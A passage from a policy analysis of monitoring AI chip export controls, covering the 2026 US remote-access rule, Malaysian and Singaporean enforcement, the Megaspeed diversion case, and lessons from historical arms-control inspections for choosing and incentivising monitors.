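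| Renting more than half of a foreign data centre | Apparently lawful, but BIS says it never was | Licence required |
| Renting a smaller share of one | Apparently lawful | Licence required above 12 million TPP |
| Renting from a data centre in the United States | Not covered | Not covered |

The January 2026 change makes it harder for host governments to justify policing chip smuggling. BIS (2026) dropped its presumption of denial for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, provided the exporter meets certain conditions. A Malaysian official could reasonably ask why customs should chase H200s that Washington might license for sale in Shanghai. Washington would answer that smuggled chips escape the conditions attached to licensed sales, but that is a weaker argument to put to a trade ministry than one based on a complete ban.

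### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November. It took effect three days later and applies while BIS collects comments. Its main new control requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from China and the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP.

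The new threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or only four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300s, with 72 chips per rack. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import in a year without a licence. BIS never enforced that Biden-era rule and has now rescinded it. As recently as May 2025, BIS guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly ten times what a site at the new threshold would draw.

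Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster across several buildings. Three unconnected data centres that each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company would apparently all stay under the threshold, though they would be a poor substitute for one large cluster in training. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Singaporean customer rents the chips and trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company.

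BIS leaves most of the checking to the companies. A chip supplier has to obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. Treating a refusal with suspicion works in models of concealment, but those models assume that evidence can't be forged, and a customer list is fairly easy to falsify. An operator can name a shell company as the customer, and a distant supplier may be unable to find out who is behind it. A host government can check its own company register and visit the address.

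An operator also needs a licence if its data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips are delivered, even if somebody else imported them. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The threat of restrictions should worry operators that plan to expand more than those that already have all the chips they want. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, and finds it unclear whether BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule.

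The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network, would be particularly difficult to police. No licence is necessary if the customer uses the chips exclusively for such a system and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. To confirm that a Chinese company stays within it, a monitor would have to know what the chips were computing at all hours. Import records and customer lists would not show that chips used to rank videos during the day were training a language model at night.

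### Licences and threats for host governments

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the product, quantity, TPP and end users every month. These reports will give BIS a running record of deliveries to American-owned data centres. The host governments will see that record only if BIS shares it.

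BIS will judge each application partly by how well the country's export controls work and how far its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to a summary in The National Law Review (2026). These two criteria can conflict. If Malaysia uncovered a smuggling ring and told BIS, the report would show that Malaysia cooperates, but also that its controls had failed to stop the ring. Whether reporting helped or hurt Malaysia would depend on which criterion BIS gave more weight.

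The Commerce Department explicitly threatens governments, saying it "will be actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond by restricting imports, requiring more licences or lowering the country's status in the American export-control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies involved or temporarily bar exports to them. BIS does not define toleration in its summary of the rule, so a government that investigates and finds nothing may still appear to tolerate evasion. Host governments therefore have a good reason to be seen investigating, though it is less certain that they have a reason to publish their findings.

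### Whether the rule covers the United Arab Emirates

The rule covers the UAE, but the UAE is not among the five countries that BIS identifies as having a high risk of diversion, and its licence requirement predates the rule. The confusion arises because two law firms describe the same provision differently. Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the new licence requirements, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reads the provision as requiring a licence only where a separate July 2026 rule already did.

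The July rule supports A&O Shearman's account. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured country group but kept the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS exempted UAE government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, other companies that it approves, and, for 270 days, the Emirati firms G42 and Core42. The November rule again based the licence requirement on country groups. The UAE was no longer in any of the groups concerned, so BIS had to name it separately to keep the July arrangement. The control on remote access applies in the UAE, as in every other foreign country.

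BIS will review licence applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval, but will review those for the five countries case by case. It justified the July upgrade partly by the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, so other governments can see that being a trusted monitor is rewarded. However, it also cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, and Malaysia cannot gain such a partnership by improving its customs checks.

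### What Malaysian law covers

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry introduced a permit for moving high-performance American AI chips. Reports differ on what it covers. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, writes that chips need a permit when they enter or leave the country. Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025) and Mondaq mention only exports, transshipments and transits.

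The narrower version is almost certainly correct. If the ministry had been issuing a permit for every import since 2025, it would hardly need the disclosure of chip imports that its minister announced in November 2026. The broader description may have arisen because goods in transit do enter Malaysia on their way to somewhere else.

Since July 2025, a dealer who re-exports American AI chips from Malaysia to China without a permit has broken Malaysian law as well as American law. The trade ministry imposed the requirement under the "catch-all" clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets it control goods that are not on its list of strategic items, while officials considered whether to add AI chips to the list. Anyone planning to move an unlisted item must give 30 days' notice, which gives officials time to investigate the buyer. Smugglers who declare servers as something else give no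 notice, so the permit requirement helps against them mainly by giving prosecutors an offence to charge and customs officers a reason to investigate the large gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade.

The permit requirement doesn't cover chips that arrive legally and stay in Malaysia. A data centre there doesn't need a permit to rent all of its computing power to a Chinese company, because it exports no hardware.

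Malaysia's planned disclosure requirement would also make data centres declare their power use, The Vanguard USA reports, and those figures could be checked against declared imports. At 1 to 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a data centre that had imported 5,000 of them should draw between 5 and 7 megawatts when busy. If it drew only 2 megawatts, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else. But a site that passed this test could still be renting all its chips to a company in China. Malaysia would also need customer lists to detect that.

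Malaysia has reasons to satisfy both Washington and its own data-centre industry. Wong reports that the industry has attracted billions in investment from companies including Microsoft, Google and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In July 2025, Malaysia also faced a 25% American tariff on its exports and a warning that goods other countries routed through it would face higher rates. A securities analyst told Wong that the trade ministry was trying to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of chip controls. The permit served both aims by addressing the re-exports that Washington was complaining about while leaving the rental business alone. That does not prove that Malaysia was protecting the business, because American guidance at the time also treated renting as lawful. If the purpose of the permit was to avoid American licence requirements, it worked for 16 months at most.

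### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, and it had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At about $31,000 a chip, that would buy nearly 150,000 H100s, or three times the cap in the running example, although some of the money must have gone to other equipment.

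American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The main dates come from The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, and those for Singapore's involvement come from The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
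| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity | Suspicion |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs service start investigating Megaspeed and other companies over possibly inaccurate declarations about server purchases | Suspicion |
| May 2025 | American investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Request for evidence |
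| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list; Singapore's police interview Alice Huang, a former managing director | Company's precaution; police interview |
| February 2026 | The police find insufficient evidence that Huang committed offences over the declarations | Finding about one person and one kind of offence |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce and Justice Departments announce that they are investigating possible criminal conduct | Suspicion |
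| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List | Administrative judgement of risk |

None of these steps is a finding that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to anyone on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and BIS will probably refuse it. BIS can add a company to the list without proving a crime, and in this case it cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users.

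Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. The US blacklist also includes Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that provided financing through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Alibaba denies Apex ever diverted restricted chips and intends to challenge the listing. American officials reportedly suspect that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing rejects. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, but its police concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They issued her a stern warning, and she may not re-enter the country.

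On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said an American law firm would make a full inventory of its chips. The inventory could be the most useful evidence in the case, because investigators could compare it with Nvidia's sales records. It would be more convincing if Singaporean or American officials picked the serial numbers to inspect, since Megaspeed is the law firm's client.

The blacklisting affects future deliveries and spare parts but does not recover chips that Megaspeed already has. Its scope is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that the entry lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replies that supplying Megaspeed with advanced AI chips is now unlawful wherever the chips were made.

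Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list 17 months before the Commerce Department blacklisted the company. A wish to avoid alerting the suspect would not easily explain the delay after October 2025, by which time press reports had made the inquiry public. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* suggests that the delay may have been part of a general policy of restraint. The department had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025, and it had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks while the administration tried to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Democratic lawmakers are also looking into whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation. The evidence for the general policy is strong, but neither that policy nor Nvidia's influence has been shown to have delayed the Megaspeed listing.

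### Singapore's position

The day after the blacklisting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around them. The two governments were working on sharing information and on a way for the United States to enforce the controls itself.

Because of this position, Singapore's investigators are asking whether anyone broke Singapore's laws, for instance by making a false declaration about a purchase of servers. A company that described its purchase truthfully and then sent the servers to China could have violated American controls without giving the police a false-declaration case. The decision in February 2026 not to pursue Huang over the declarations is therefore very weak evidence about where the chips went. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

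A separate fraud case in Singapore concerns servers that may have contained restricted chips. Profit by Pakistan Today reports that Malaysia began investigating in early 2025 whether the same shipments had broken Malaysian law. A fraud conviction could show that a buyer lied about the servers without showing who eventually used them.

The prime minister also said that Singapore lacked full information on where the chips ended up. It had asked the United States for information, but "not all of it was forthcoming". Singapore is still working with American officials to establish who the end users of Megaspeed's chips were and whether the transaction documents are genuine. The Americans asked Nvidia for its sales records, while Singapore has the purchase declarations and can question the people who signed them. Neither set of evidence is enough to trace a server from the factory to its user,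 and much of Megaspeed's network is in Malaysia and Thailand, outside the reach of both governments.

Singapore's interest in remaining a trusted trading hub could make it more or less willing to act against chip diversion. It gains from the trade, but it could lose access to American technology if Washington decides that restricted chips are being diverted through Singapore. Its police and customs service began their investigation eight months before the press reported on the American one, which suggests that embarrassment was not Singapore's only reason to act. However, Singapore had announced no charges against Megaspeed by the time of the blacklisting, 21 months into its investigation. It may have proceeded slowly to protect its reputation as a hub, or because it was waiting for documents from abroad.

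### Which failures came from interest, law and data

The best explanation for why Chinese companies could rent American chips is a gap in the law. Until November 2026, BIS had told the industry that providing computing capacity was not an export, and Malaysia's permit applied only to chips leaving the country. Even an unbiased host government would have had no violation to report. This holds even if the older rule already covered majority users, as BIS claims, because a monitor cannot be expected to enforce an interpretation that BIS has not announced.

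Smuggling is different because it was illegal throughout, and the failure there was mostly a lack of data. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports, which implies that its government has no complete record of who brings the chips in. Singapore does not know where many of the chips go. Both governments could have required such records earlier, so the lack of data is partly a result of missing law. The United States also withheld some of the information Singapore requested.

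The clearest sign of interest is on the American side. The Commerce Department took 17 months to follow Nvidia's example, while it was avoiding new listings to protect relations with Beijing. Better reports from Singapore would probably not have made the department act much sooner.

Malaysia's motives are harder to judge. It moved quickly on re-exports when tariffs were at stake but did not announce a disclosure requirement for imports until 16 months later. It may have wanted to protect its data centres, or it may just have been slow to legislate. Its motives should become clearer once the disclosures begin. A government serious about monitoring would send inspectors when a data centre's power use did not match its imports, while one shielding the industry would collect the figures without acting on them.

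## Choosing the monitor

If the planned disclosures showed that Malaysia was shielding its data centres, Washington could not replace Malaysia with a better monitor, because no other government can order the companies there to admit inspectors. Enforcers often have more choice. The large power in the running example could rely on an ally, a client, a host government, a neighbour openly hostile to the rival, or a body that several states run together.

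### Four questions about each candidate

The enforcer should start from the breach it most needs to hear about, because a good monitor for one kind of breach may be useless for another. A customs service that can trace rented chips through customer lists has no way to look inside a converted factory across the border. With a particular breach in mind, the enforcer can ask:

1. What can the candidate see? The answer should name the records, places and people it can reach, and the size of breach it would probably miss.
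2. Which way does it lean? Since a message against the monitor's leaning is the most convincing, the enforcer needs to know whether an accusation or an all-clear would change its decision.
3. What would it lose if the enforcer caught it misreporting? This depends on how likely discovery is, and on whether the enforcer would really carry out the punishment.
4. Will the restricted actor admit it? Inspectors need permission, but a monitor that uses spies or its own customs records does not.

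A candidate with excellent sources can still be the wrong choice if it often fails to report what it notices. The chance that the enforcer hears of a breach is the chance that the monitor notices it multiplied by the chance that the monitor then reports it. Suppose an ally that trades heavily with the rival would notice 80% of breaches but report only half of those, while a more distant ally would notice 50% and report 90% of those. The enforcer would hear of 40% of breaches from the first ally and 45% from the second.

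| Candidate | What it sees best | Which way it leans | What it loses if caught misreporting | Will the restricted actor admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Whatever its own agents, satellites and intercepts pick up | Varies with its trade, its borders and its fear of the enforcer's response | The enforcer's trust, and the intelligence it receives in return | Rarely, since it would probably share what it learned |
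| Client | Border traffic and local contacts | Towards alarm, if its support depends on the threat | Money and protection, if the enforcer can afford to withdraw them | Almost never |
| Host government | Import records, company registers, customer lists and meter readings on its own territory | Towards silence, since it taxes the businesses involved | Chip licences and investment | Not needed on its own territory |
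| Hostile neighbour | Defectors and long-standing informants | Towards accusation | Little, since the enforcer already discounts its accusations | No |
| Joint body with the restricted actor as a member | Declared sites and their records | Towards keeping the agreement alive | The agreement itself | Yes, on terms that it helps to write |

Threats work less well on client states than their dependence suggests. If the enforcer has a naval base in the client state, both governments know that the enforcer is unlikely to cut off aid over a misleading report. A hostile neighbour has little to lose, so the enforcer should rely mainly on the claims it can check, such as the address of a building.

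In the running example, no candidate does well on all four questions. A joint body could check the rival's four declared data centres, but it would need a lead before it could ask to visit the converted factory. The neighbour has informants who could supply that lead, though the rival would never let the neighbour's officers in. The enforcer would therefore do best to use the neighbour for leads and the joint body for inspections.

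### When victims make good monitors

Monitoring can cost less if it is done by the people a breach would harm. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) uses this idea to explain why some treaties have inspectors while others rely on complaints. The idea comes from research on the US Congress, which often leaves citizens and interest groups to report problems at a government agency instead of inspecting the agency itself.

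Victims are cheap monitors only if they can feel the effect of a breach and tell who caused it. An exporter whose goods face an illegal import restriction knows both immediately. Fishing crews may notice that their catch has shrunk without knowing which fleet took too much. With secret arming, usually nobody feels the effect until the state tests or uses the weapon. Dai argues that this is why states pay the IAEA to carry out nuclear inspections but leave most monitoring of trade rules to companies.

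Hidden AI chips resemble hidden weapons in this respect. The neighbour has a reason to search because it may one day suffer from what the rival does with its extra 15,000 H100-equivalents, but the search is no easier for it than for anyone else in its position. Victims notice more when other limits are breached. A bank that suffers an AI-assisted attack notices the attack but may not know whose model the attacker used. A company whose model a rival has distilled can see suspicious accounts, although proxies hide who runs them.

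The victim best placed to monitor may be a law-abiding data-centre operator. If it turns away a Chinese customer who has no licence and then sees a competitor serve that customer, it knows what the violation was and who committed it.

Dai also asks whether victims' governments want to protect them, because a government can ignore a complaint. The operator's government may prefer to keep the competitor's taxes, so the enforcer would need a way to hear from the operator directly. Even then, the operator might keep quiet, since it would bear the cost of collecting evidence while all its honest competitors shared the benefit. Dai's solution to the cost of joint monitoring is that a few states may care enough to pay for all of it. In AI, the enforcer is the obvious payer, but its funding would make the monitor more dependent on it.

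Dai illustrates the theory with well-known treaties but does not test it statistically. One example, the International Labour Organization, is still useful for designing a joint body. Governments have submitted more than 80% of the reports they owe it in every year except during the Second World War, a much better record than under human rights treaties. Workers and employers have seats there beside governments and can contradict an official report. A joint body for AI could similarly give seats to chipmakers or data-centre staff.

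### Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The victors sent commissions to supervise disarmament, including the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission for the army. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the system failed even though the inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked.

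The commissions' mandate was narrower than their access. The mandate covered the treaty clauses that had deadlines, but it was unclear from the start whether it also covered permanent rules such as the ban on importing and exporting arms. It also applied only inside Germany. The arms manufacturer Krupp developed artillery and tanks at plants it owned in Sweden and the Netherlands, which the treaty did not explicitly forbid, and German pilots trained in secret at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Chinese companies used a similar gap when they rented chips in Malaysia.

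France and Britain, the two main members, disagreed about how strictly to enforce the terms. Most of the fighting had taken place in France, and the French insisted on strict enforcement of every clause. Britain wanted Germany to carry out the main provisions quickly so that the commissions could leave within months, and it worried more about the Soviet Union and an overly dominant France. Officers from the same country also disagreed. J. H. Morgan, a British brigadier-general who pursued even the smallest discrepancies, clashed repeatedly with his British superior and resigned in 1923.

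Germany also influenced how the inspectors used their rights, through a liaison committee that the Allies had it appoint. The committee's first head was a Prussian general who strongly opposed the treaty. His officers delayed visits, often citing safety, and German factories almost always knew about "surprise" inspections in advance. After France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany refused to accept their inspectors, and inspections nearly stopped for most of the year.

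Germany destroyed almost all its tanks and heavy artillery and, under threat of occupation, reportedly cut its army to the permitted size. But in December 1924 the Allied inspectors reported that it had rebuilt its general staff, kept excess equipment and failed to reorganise its police. The Allies nevertheless left the northern Rhineland in January 1926 and closed the commissions a year later, with most of these issues unresolved. The League of Nations then became responsible for monitoring but did nothing.

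Better inspectors would have found more, including the tanks that Krupp designed under the name "tractors". But much of the failure came after detection. According to Koch and colleagues, when a former German head of government listed the violations in parliament in December 1926, the Allies had long known about all of them except the cooperation with Russia. Their study covers only cases in which a state undoubtedly cheated, so it cannot show how often such commissions succeed. But the study suggests that an enforcer should ask the members of a joint body what they would want to do about a violation before asking them to look for one.

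### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil each developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection in the 1980s, and each suspected the other might want a bomb. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that all nuclear material in both countries stayed in peaceful use. Inspectors from each country visit sites in the other, and each country appoints two of the four members of the governing commission.

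Argentina and Brazil have reason to be suspicious of each other, but each must also accept the same scrutiny it demands. If Argentine inspectors demanded to see secrets they did not need, Brazil could demand the same in Argentina, so requests stay reasonable. This reciprocity could also lead the two countries to quietly agree to overlook each other's faults. That is one reason it helps that the IAEA also inspects both countries under a separate four-party agreement.

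Even so, access has limits. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its new centrifuges at Resende to keep IAEA inspectors from seeing the technology. Later that year, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a way for inspectors to account for the uranium without fully seeing the machines.

Nobody has publicly reported that Argentina or Brazil diverted nuclear material. But the two governments had been building trust since the mid-1980s, and their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants before ABACC existed. The agency may have only confirmed a decision that both had already made, so its record does not show that it would catch a determined cheat.

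ABACC also depends on both countries accepting the same obligations. An enforcer that limits only its rival's chips offers no inspections of its own facilities in return. The United States could propose an arrangement like ABACC to China only if it were willing to open American data centres to Chinese inspectors.

### Monitoring North Korea from outside

A United Nations panel of experts reported on sanctions against North Korea until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. That October, 11 states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. These states gave the team its task of reporting violations of the UN sanctions, without a mandate from the Security Council.

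The members agree on their aim far more than Britain and France did, since all of them want the sanctions enforced. This makes the team quicker, but its accusations are less persuasive to anyone who doubts its motives. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so an accusation that survived their objections carried more weight.

The team has no access to North Korea, so its members combine their own intelligence with evidence from outside the country, such as ship movements and the records of companies that North Korean hackers have robbed. Its first report, in May 2025, described arms transfers and other military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which a panel with a Russian member would have struggled to agree on. Its second, in October 2025, covered North Korean cyber theft and North Korean computer workers who hide their nationality to earn money abroad. North Korea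 rejects the team as illegitimate. The team cannot punish anyone, but its members can use the findings to choose targets for their own sanctions.

This is the easiest of the three models to copy for AI export controls. Governments that want those controls to work could compare their customs records and investigate the same dealers without China's permission. They would still learn little about data centres inside China.

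### How inspections can endanger the inspected state

A state may refuse inspectors even if it has no violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is not arming may also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough transparency to reassure one side without making the other too vulnerable, and for many weapons no level of access does both.

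In the model, two states divide something of value, and one of them can try to arm. An agreement with inspections has to give that state at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, and give its opponent at least as much as the opponent could get by attacking using what the inspectors had learned.

Suppose the enforcer and the rival divide a total of 100. If the rival expels the inspectors and tries to arm, it has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 60 to it and failure 30, and the attempt reduces either payoff by 1. The rival can expect 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 32 from trying. An agreement must leave it at least 32, so the enforcer can have at most 68. If the inspectors' findings make an attack worth 72 to the enforcer, no division satisfies both. If the inspectors learn less, and an attack is worth only 60, an agreement is possible, provided the inspections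 still catch enough cheating to deter it.

Coe and Vaynman also show that the two sides can reach an agreement without inspections if other evidence, such as satellite images, is good enough. Without an agreement, the state in their model stays closed to avoid weakening itself in a conflict, even though its opponent already knows it will arm. This is another reason not to treat secrecy as proof of a violation when the rival never agreed to a limit.

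Choosing an ally as the inspector does not solve this problem. Although the neighbour in the running example might have too small an air force to threaten the rival's data centres, the rival would be as exposed as if the enforcer had inspected them itself if the neighbour passed on its findings. A promise not to share would be hard to believe, because the neighbour could share the findings without leaving a trace and would probably receive something valuable in return. The rival would therefore be wise to admit allied inspectors only where it would admit the enforcer's.

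For AI, the danger depends on what a monitor needs to know. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, checking the size of a training run might require chip inventories, network traffic and details of how the chips are connected. From these data, the monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. It could also store the data and learn more from them years later with better tools.

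Counting racks reveals less, because an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The inspector does learn where the computer is, but that hardly matters for a 100-megawatt site, which satellites can already see. A 1-megawatt site in an ordinary building is protected from attack mainly by the secrecy of its address. The rival therefore has most to lose from inspections at small sites, which are also where the enforcer most needs them.

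One possible solution is to limit what the monitor can collect, a requirement that War on the Rocks calls "filterability". The equipment and the rules would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the monitor had collected, kept and passed on. Whether this would work against a hostile government remains conjecture, and it would not limit what the monitor learned through its own spies.

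### Monitors that the United States and China might accept

The most recent joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), leaves the choice of monitor open. It discusses verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, more testing and more discussion with officials and industry. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

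That emphasis on shared development makes an American ally an unlikely official monitor. If Japan inspected Chinese data centres with equipment that only Japan and the United States had examined, China would have to trust the equipment as well as the inspectors. A technical proof that both sides could check would reduce the need to trust whoever delivered it, but someone would still have to look for hidden chips.

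The analysis in War on the Rocks suggests a joint secretariat for a modest agreement in which both countries declare large training runs in advance. The secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for limited access if the two did not match. As with ABACC, both powers would govern the body and open their own facilities. The secretariat would also depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. Both powers might then accept records from Malaysia or the UAE about those states' own data centres, even if they would not trust either state to inspect theirs.

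The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Those institutes have useful skills, but some, such as Britain's, belong to American allies, so China would have more reason to accept their methods than their staff. If each side reported on itself, they would not have to agree on an inspector, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

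Neither the United States nor China is close to needing a monitor. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump and President Xi agreed at their November meeting that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement mentioned it. Even a monitor that both sides trusted could not check a commitment without a text defining what counts as a violation.

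### What the San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to

The American government has made more progress organising its partners. On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is short and general. The signatories agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and affirm that protecting both is a shared task.

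The Declaration's most relevant passage for monitoring reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. Each government can therefore sign without promising to enforce anyone else's rules. Nine days later, Singapore's prime minister said that his country does not enforce American export controls, which does not contradict the Declaration.

The Declaration does not require its signatories to count chips, inspect data centres, audit customers or report what they find. It sets no penalty for a government that ignores it and does not mention rented computing. Its language on sensitive technology includes "illicit transfer", which VOA (2026) paraphrases as smuggling, but it leaves each government to decide which transfers are illicit.

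The list of signatories also omits several countries where monitors would be most useful. Of the five countries that BIS considers especially likely places for diversion, Singapore signed, but Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not. South Korea, home to two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, did not.

China would almost certainly reject the group as inspectors. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. According to VOA, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing opposes closed groupings in AI. The signatories could still monitor from outside, as the North Korea team does.

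Whether they will do so depends largely on the working groups they have resolved to set up. The State Department proposes five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. The supply-chain groups could agree on a common format for import records, which would make it easier to spot servers that leave one country and never arrive in another. They could also settle what information signatories must share with each other during an investigation, such as the information Singapore requested from the United States in the Megaspeed case.

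## Supervising the monitor and exchanging intelligence with it

A working group can agree on the format of import records, but a government that would be harmed by what its records show still has a reason to omit some. The enforcer can respond by watching the monitor's work more closely or by changing what the monitor gains and loses by reporting, both of which intelligence services have long done to one another.

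### How dominant states supervise their partners

Walsh, in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007), asks how governments share intelligence with partners they distrust. The sender can invent intelligence, hold it back or exaggerate how good its sources are. The recipient can pass it to a third country, deliberately or because a spy works in its offices. Fear for their reputation deters many states from breaking other agreements, but it works poorly here because secrecy makes lies hard to discover, and a government that publicly accuses its partner of lying has to reveal what the partner sent.

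Walsh finds that governments often solve this problem with hierarchy. The dominant state interprets the agreement, oversees its partner's work and may punish cheating. The subordinate state accepts this in exchange for aid, protection or intelligence. Both sides will want such an arrangement when they gain a lot from sharing, when cheating would do serious harm, and when the oversight is not too burdensome.

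His clearest case is West Germany. After the Second World War, the United States knew little about Soviet forces in eastern Europe. Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt his service under US Army supervision. His organisation questioned thousands of refugees, ran listening posts and recruited agents in the East. American officials valued its reports but feared that Soviet spies had penetrated it and that its former Nazis could be blackmailed.

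When West Germany became a state in 1949, it took over most government offices from the occupiers, but the CIA kept charge of Gehlen's organisation. The CIA decided what intelligence the organisation should collect, stationed officers in each of its departments and received all its reports. The CIA also insisted on knowing the names of the staff, which caused particular friction with Gehlen. US Army Intelligence ran counter-intelligence operations against the organisation. In return, the United States paid for much of the organisation's work and let the Germans build a service of their own. The arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

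The United States trusted Britain more and controlled it less. As Walsh reconstructs the postwar agreement on signals intelligence, the two countries divided the world between them, adopted common security rules and limited who could see shared material. But the United States paid most of the cost, and its staff in Britain and British territories had direct access to most of the raw intercepts. British cheating would also have done less damage, because the two countries' intelligence efforts overlapped.

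These cases show that American officials wanted more control where they had less trust, but not that control made the reports more honest. The control was also incomplete. By the early 1950s the United States no longer insisted on thorough checks for war criminals, and dozens of Gehlen's staff had served in the Gestapo or the SS intelligence service. Walsh also accepts that the occupation made the Germans easier to control. An enforcer today could hardly station officers in every department of Malaysia's trade ministry, so it would have to rely more on incentives.

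### What makes a monitor report a breach

In the running example, suppose accusing the rival would cost the neighbour 100 in lost trade and retaliation. The enforcer pays 20 for a report and imposes a penalty of 400 if it discovers that the neighbour hid a breach. Let *q* be the chance of that discovery.

1. If the neighbour reports a breach, it ends up with 20 − 100 = −80.
2. If it hides the breach, it can expect −400*q*.
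3. Reporting is therefore better only if 400*q* is more than 80, which means that *q* must exceed 20%.

For any loss *L*, reward *R* and penalty *F*, the chance of discovery has to exceed (*L* − *R*)/*F*. The enforcer can lower this threshold by raising the reward or the penalty, or by reducing the neighbour's loss, for instance by compensating its exporters or concealing the source of the evidence.

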